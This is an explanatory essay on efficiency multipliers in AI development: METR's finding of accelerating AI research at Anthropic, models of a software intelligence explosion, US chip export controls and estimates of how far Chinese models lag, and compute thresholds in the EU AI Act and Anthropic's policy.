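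METR measured acceleration in AECI points a year, without converting them to compute. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, which METR said could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more to benchmarks.

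According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could still fit a one-time jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. In Mowshowitz's view, adding recent unreleased internal models rules out that explanation and raises an earlier estimate of 1.7 to 1.9.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speedup, though other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025.

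Readers cannot check these judgements because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The redactions include METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, the closest thing in the assessment to an efficiency multiplier. The public can see that scores rose faster, but not how much more capability Anthropic now gets from each computing operation.

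The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration could be the result of the same change in training methods, made later. This would explain why the industry's best scores did not double their pace a second time, to four times the original. It is also compatible with METR's view that factors other than AI contributed at the start. The dispute is about what has sustained the faster pace since then, and the evidence on that is mostly redacted.

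Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when progress becomes twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

Forecasters reacted within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, or about 2^0.8. That is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. The whole group now expects one in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is a large change to make from one company's index and a judgement whose basis is secret. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues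 (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

### What a doubled pace requires

Effective compute is the product of actual compute and efficiency, so doubling the pace of progress without faster growth in actual compute requires a much larger efficiency gain. At 10 index points per tenfold increase in compute, 15.5 points a year is a 35-fold yearly increase in effective compute, and twice that pace is 35², or about 1,200-fold. If actual compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the yearly efficiency gain has to rise from about 9-fold to about 300-fold. These figures depend heavily on the assumed slope, which is a good reason to report acceleration in points, as METR did.

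Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes the same argument with growth rates. If progress doubles while compute growth stays the same,

required speedup in efficiency growth = 2 + (ln g / ln e)

where g and e are the original yearly growth factors for compute and efficiency. The result is 3 if the two contributed equally, and 2.5 if efficiency contributed twice as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

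Research also needs compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, making efficiency grow two to three times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour, the square of the speedup. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra suggests that labour must now be about 10 times as productive. Staff at Anthropic report about 12 times. The agreement is encouraging, but both figures are uncertain. Giving labour a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5 would lower the range from 4–9 to about 3–6.

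### The software intelligence explosion

If AI can do AI research, better software might produce AI that is better at research, which would improve the software further. Whether this feedback loop speeds up or fades depends on the returns to research, usually written r. Doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r.

Suppose AI does all the research, and the amount it does each month is proportional to the efficiency of its software. To double efficiency again, cumulative research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), while effort per month doubles. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so the doublings speed up if r is above 1 and slow down if r is below 1.

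The yearly efficiency gain enters through the estimate of r:

r = ln(yearly efficiency gain) / ln(yearly growth in total research effort)

Many estimates of r assume that efficiency has grown 3-fold a year, as Epoch AI notes. Assuming 10-fold growth instead multiplies r by 2.1 and makes an explosion look much more likely. Accounting for scale dependence lowers the estimate. If part of the measured gain came from applying old inventions to larger training runs, that part should not count towards r, because research effort didn't produce it.

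The table assumes that total research effort has grown 2.5-fold a year:

| Yearly efficiency gain | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| 3×, all from research | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| 10×, all from research | 2.5 | 0.66 |
| 10×, of which 4× from larger training runs | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10×, with 91% of its logarithm from larger training runs | 0.23 | about 10 |

The 91% in the last row comes from Gundlach and colleagues. It is probably too high for recent progress because their experiments left out new data and post-training, but even a moderate share is enough to cancel the effect of the higher rate.

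Anson Ho concluded that an explosion is less likely than he had thought, though still possible. Training compute would limit how fast software could improve, and researchers would need large experiments to find out which ideas work at scale. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pre-training, has said that many ideas look good in small models but fail in large ones. Ho puts the chance of efficiency improving 100,000-fold in a single year at about 15%. Better data is the main way around the limit, since AI researchers might be able to build better training tasks without a larger training run.

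## Use in export-control policy

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the debate over whether the restrictions work often depends on a compute multiplier. Suppose Chinese developers have a tenth as much compute as American developers, but their models are only eight months behind. They may be using compute unusually well, or having a tenth of the compute may only set a developer back about eight months.

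### DeepSeek in January 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that scored close to OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day as investors wondered how many chips developers would need. Some commentators concluded that the export controls were futile, since a company with so little hardware had nearly caught up. They also argued that Chinese engineers might have learned to use chips more efficiently because of the shortage.

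Dario Amodei responded that month in an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He used "compute multiplier" to mean the saving in compute from a single new idea. He wrote that leading companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and very occasionally 10, and guessed that their combined effect is a fourfold gain each year.

Amodei's guess that training efficiency improves about fourfold a year implies that a model matching a year-old American one should cost a quarter as much to train. He judged DeepSeek-V3 to be worse than the leading American models by about a factor of two on the scaling curve, so a developer keeping up with the trend would have spent about an eighth as much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, his company's 2024 model, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If it cost $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much, slightly worse than the trend.

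This conclusion depends on the guess that the yearly gain is fourfold. V3 would be ahead of the trend if the gain were twofold, since the expected saving would be a factor of four, but far behind it if the gain were tenfold and the expected saving a factor of 20. Amodei also runs a company that competes with DeepSeek, and he did not publish Sonnet's exact cost.

The rest of Amodei's argument doesn't depend on that guess. Companies that find a multiplier usually spend the savings on a more capable model, because extra capability is worth so much. Each chip then produces more capability, so access to chips becomes more valuable. He expected that building AI that outperforms nearly all people at nearly everything would take millions of chips, and he thought only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting that many.

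### Efficiency for leaders and followers

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of rising compute efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given capability, and the performance effect is that each developer gets more capability from the compute it already has. The largest developers therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, and rising efficiency lets the others follow sooner.

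A hypothetical example shows how large both effects can be. A leader has ten times a follower's compute, they are equally efficient, and each increases its compute fourfold a year. If efficiency never improves, the follower needs 20 months to reach the leader's present capability. If efficiency improves sixfold a year for both, the follower needs less than nine months, but the leader has ten times as much effective compute throughout.

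Whether efficiency improvements undermine export controls depends on the purpose of the controls. In this example, the improvements would remove more than half of the delay from controls meant to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach, but would not weaken controls meant to preserve a lead, as long as the leader adopts the same improvements.

### The inference as an equation

The policy question needs the efficiency multiplier of a Chinese model relative to an American one:

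efficiency multiplier = Q / 10^(G / s), where G = v × lag / 12

Q is the American model's training compute divided by the Chinese model's. G is the capability gap in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), v is the number of points the best models gain per year, and the lag is in months. The slope s is the number of points a tenfold increase in compute adds.

| Term | Source of the number | How firm it is |
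|---|---|---|
| Lag | Benchmark results | Measured, but varies with the tests |
| v | Trend in record ECI scores | Measured for the past, and the pace has changed |
| s | Old Llama families | Extrapolated to much larger models |
| Q | Spending, chip sales and smuggling estimates | Mostly guessed |

Setting the multiplier to 1 gives the lag that a compute shortage would cause between equally efficient developers:

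lag = 12 × s × log₁₀ Q / v

If a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points (s) and scores rise by 15.5 points a year (v), the rate Epoch AI measured up to the end of 2025, then a developer with a tenth of its rivals' compute but equal efficiency would be 7.7 months behind them. A Chinese developer that has a tenth of its American rivals' compute and is eight months behind would therefore be about as efficient as they are.

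None of this isolates the effect of the controls, which requires another ratio, the one that would exist without them. Nobody can observe it.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Much of the official evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance and cost. That November, it rated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model to date, though behind the leading American models.

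CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro was the first of its 2026 evaluations to express the capability gap in months. CAISI (2026) fitted a one-parameter item response model to results from 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of five subjects. V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked similar to models only two months old.

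The eight-month figure is more credible, because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included private ones. The figure still depends heavily on the choice of tasks. V4 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, but it scored 44% to Opus 4.6's 60% on PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language.

CAISI also gives each model a score, and every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of success on any given task. This 14 is a ratio of odds, and converting it into a compute multiplier would require testing a reference family on the same tasks to show how many CAISI points a tenfold increase in compute adds.

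Two months later the gap looked smaller. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), that model, released in June, matched GPT-5.2 from the previous December in overall capabilities and Opus 4.6 from February in cyber capabilities. It was therefore six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber capabilities.

In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to shrink the gap further. Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in front-end coding comparisons run by the evaluator Arena. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had shrunk from years to months and now, seemingly, to weeks.

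A week after the release, *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) reported a much larger gap in hacking skills. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so on 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The institutes did not estimate an overall lag for K3, and its combined cyber score has a wide interval because it comes from a single benchmark. This gap is compatible with the earlier result because building a web page that people like and breaking into a browser are different skills.

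Estimates of the lag are steadier when they come from longer series. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months on the ECI since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. The UK institute put open models four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. By that measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December.

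A shorter lag is weaker evidence of Chinese efficiency than it appears, because the lag formula divides by the pace of progress, so faster progress also shortens the lag. With the 1.4-fold speedup that METR estimated across all developers, a developer with a tenfold compute shortage would be 5.5 months behind an equally efficient rival, instead of 7.7. With the 1.9-fold speedup for Anthropic alone, the lag would be 4.1 months.

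### How much less compute they have

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the ratio between leading American and Chinese developers at about 10 to 1 in December 2026. Other estimates are close, although they count different things. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives the United States a ninefold advantage in AI compute over China. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, gives it a sevenfold advantage and a lead of six to nine months. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

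The equation needs the ratio between two models' training compute, which can be quite different from the ratio between their developers' total research compute. By Denain and Wu's figures, MiniMax puts a 2.4 times larger share of its research compute into final training runs than OpenAI does. At those shares, if OpenAI had ten times as much research compute as MiniMax, it would use only 4.2 times as much in final training runs.

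Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If an analyst estimates that China has one unit of compute and the United States has ten, but misses half a unit of smuggled chips in China, the true ratio is 6.7 and the Chinese developers are a third less efficient than the analyst thinks.

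Export controls are also only part of the reason for the shortage. Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese AI companies were short of capital as well as chips. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, roughly 4.5 times Alibaba's yearly average. If a 4.5-fold gap would exist without the controls, they account for only the remaining factor of 2.2 in a tenfold gap, or less than three months of lag. This probably underestimates the effect of the controls, because Alibaba might plan to spend more if it could buy the chips it wants.

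### From eight months to a multiplier

DeepSeek V4's eight-month lag, for example, is a gap of 10.3 index points at 15.5 points a year. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, the American model has 10^1.03, or about 11, times V4's effective compute. If the American model used ten times as much actual compute, V4's efficiency multiplier is 10/11, or about 0.9.

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

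| Assumption | Gap in points | Effective compute ratio | V4's efficiency multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10.3 | 11 | 0.9 |
| Lag of 2 months, from DeepSeek's chosen tests | 2.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Progress 1.4 times as fast | 14.5 | 28 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 slope, about 7 points per tenfold | 10.3 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Llama 2 slope, about 12 points per tenfold | 10.3 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Threefold compute gap | 10.3 | 11 | 0.3 |
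| Thirtyfold compute gap | 10.3 | 11 | 2.8 |

Suppose the lag could be wrong by two months either way, an error in the slope could change the effective compute ratio by a factor of 2, and the compute gap could be wrong by a factor of 3. If these errors are independent, combining them puts the multiplier between about 0.2 and 4. DeepSeek could be several times less efficient than its American rivals or several times more efficient, and a policymaker can't tell which from the lag alone.

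A claim of extraordinary efficiency is harder to support. With an effective compute ratio of 11, V4 would be ten times as efficient only if the American model had used about 110 times as much compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek is 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, which is far below ten.

CAISI's cost comparison is based on the price of answering questions, so it doesn't directly measure training efficiency. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar capability, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

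### Whether efficiency can close a tenfold gap

Epoch AI argues in an April 2026 essay that a developer with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier through efficiency, because an improvement narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller developer more than the larger one.

Epoch AI expects larger developers to innovate at least as fast as those with less compute, such as DeepSeek. Testing whether an idea works at scale takes compute, and some ideas, such as the Transformer, help more in larger runs. The richer companies also pay more, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. A shortage of compute still encourages inventiveness. DeepSeek devised more efficient methods for attention and reinforcement learning, and a company with small training runs loses less if a risky design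 fails.

Copying an advance is easier than inventing it. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of o1's release. But a developer who learned every secret behind a model on its release day would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leaders would keep improving their models during that time. American companies can also copy Chinese developers, who make this easy by publishing their methods and models.

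The sharing of efficiency gains weakens the argument that export controls backfire by forcing Chinese companies to become efficient. If DeepSeek publishes a method that halves the compute it needs, its rivals can use it too, and the ratio of their effective compute to DeepSeek's returns to where it was. The argument would be much stronger for savings that a developer keeps secret, or that work only on small clusters or Chinese chips.

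Of the options, distillation favors followers the most, because only they have a stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses that it makes a tenfold gap several times smaller, which would still leave part of the gap. According to the essay, the evidence is limited, and a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could overturn its conclusion.

### Capability that comes from American models

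In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (1 December 2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer objected to how the debate uses the lag. They want to know what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down to work on safety. The answer depends on where Chinese capability comes from. Some comes from domestic compute, talent and data, and some comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers, and the use of American models in research.

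An efficiency multiplier combines gains from distillation with other efficiency gains. If distillation cut the compute V4 needed by a factor of three, then without it the effective compute ratio would be about 32 instead of 11, and V4's efficiency multiplier would be 0.3 instead of 0.9. At the old pace of progress, the lag would be about a year instead of eight months.

If American companies paused, a follower relying on distillation would keep closing the gap until it neared the capability of the best model it could learn from. After that, its progress would depend on its own chips and its own efficiency of 0.3. Extrapolating from the fast catch-up would therefore predict that China would overtake the United States much sooner than it could. But a pause would also give Chinese developers time to build more of their own capacity.

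tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because its influence is plausibly large and it is relatively fixable. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has made a similar accusation against Moonshot. How much these models gained from it is unknown, so the factor of three is only an illustration.

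Parrack is less worried about slowing down. With nine times the compute, the United States can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, and this advantage grows as AI does more of the research. The lead would then consist mainly of chips rather than a few months of accumulated research. Parrack also considers ways this could fail, including China pooling its compute when American companies can't, or export controls no longer working during the slowdown.

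### The November 2026 rule

Chinese developers had been able to get around the ban on chip sales by renting American chips in other countries. The Commerce Department restricted this in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* explains that the rule also adds licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of smuggling and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

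Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

A longer release cycle increases a developer's average lag because a released model stays the same while the frontier advances. The average lag includes about half the time between releases, so going from six months to twelve would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release day as before. These expectations come from people with an interest in the outcome, and two weeks of enforcement can't confirm them.

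Rhodium Group estimates how the national compute gap could develop under looser and stricter policies. The last column below converts each ratio into the lag it would cause between equally efficient developers, at 15.5 index points a year:

| Policy and year | US compute relative to China's | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Looser, 2027 | 7× | 6.5 |
| Looser, 2030, Chinese chip production disappoints | 5× | 5.4 |
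| Looser, 2030, Chinese chip production succeeds | 3× | 3.7 |
| Strict, 2027 | 12× | 8.4 |
| Strict, 2030, Chinese chip production disappoints | 17× | 9.5 |
| Strict, 2030, Chinese chip production succeeds | 5× | 5.4 |

Strict enforcement raises the 2027 compute ratio from 6 to 12, which adds only 2.3 months of lag. The formula is logarithmic, so each doubling of the ratio adds the same number of months. The conversion probably understates the long-run effect because it leaves out the experiments that a developer with less compute never runs.

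Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia, and others have made the best-known argument against strict controls, which is that they speed up China's own chip industry and end its dependence on American hardware. If they are right, and Chinese chip production succeeds only under strict controls, the ratio in 2030 is 5 under either policy on the table's estimates. Strict controls would then leave the United States no worse off in relative compute by 2030, though it would have lost the sales and China would be better placed for the following decade. If Chinese production would succeed or fail regardless of policy, strict controls leave a larger gap in both cases.

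### Compute thresholds in law and company policy

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including compute used for later fine-tuning.

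Neither figure adjusts for efficiency. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take 1.7 × 10²⁴ in a year and 2.8 × 10²³ in two. A law meant to catch a particular dangerous capability would therefore need to lower its threshold over time, while one meant to catch only the most advanced models would need to raise it, because developers keep using more compute. The AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold in response to better algorithms or hardware, but does not include a formula for doing so.

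An effective compute threshold adjusts automatically as algorithms improve. Anthropic's policy formerly used one, requiring a comprehensive assessment when effective compute increased fourfold. The policy also required an assessment after six months' worth of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods, which a measure based on training compute might miss.

On the general index, a fourfold increase in effective compute equals about 6 points using the average Llama slope, 4 using Llama 3.1's and 7 using Llama 2's. Epoch AI's intervals for individual models are three to five points wide, so a score near the trigger could easily fall on either side of it. At 15.5 points a year, the best models would cross the trigger about every five months, nearly as often as a calendar-based trigger would require a review. Anthropic used its own tests, so its margins of error may have been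 smaller.

Version 3 of the policy, introduced in February 2026, dropped the fourfold trigger. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months, and the policy uses effective compute mainly to define a doubling in the pace of progress. A fixed schedule needs no reference curve, but the amount of progress between reports depends on the pace. Six months at 15.5 points a year corresponds to a 6-fold rise in effective compute, and six months at twice that pace corresponds to a 35-fold rise.
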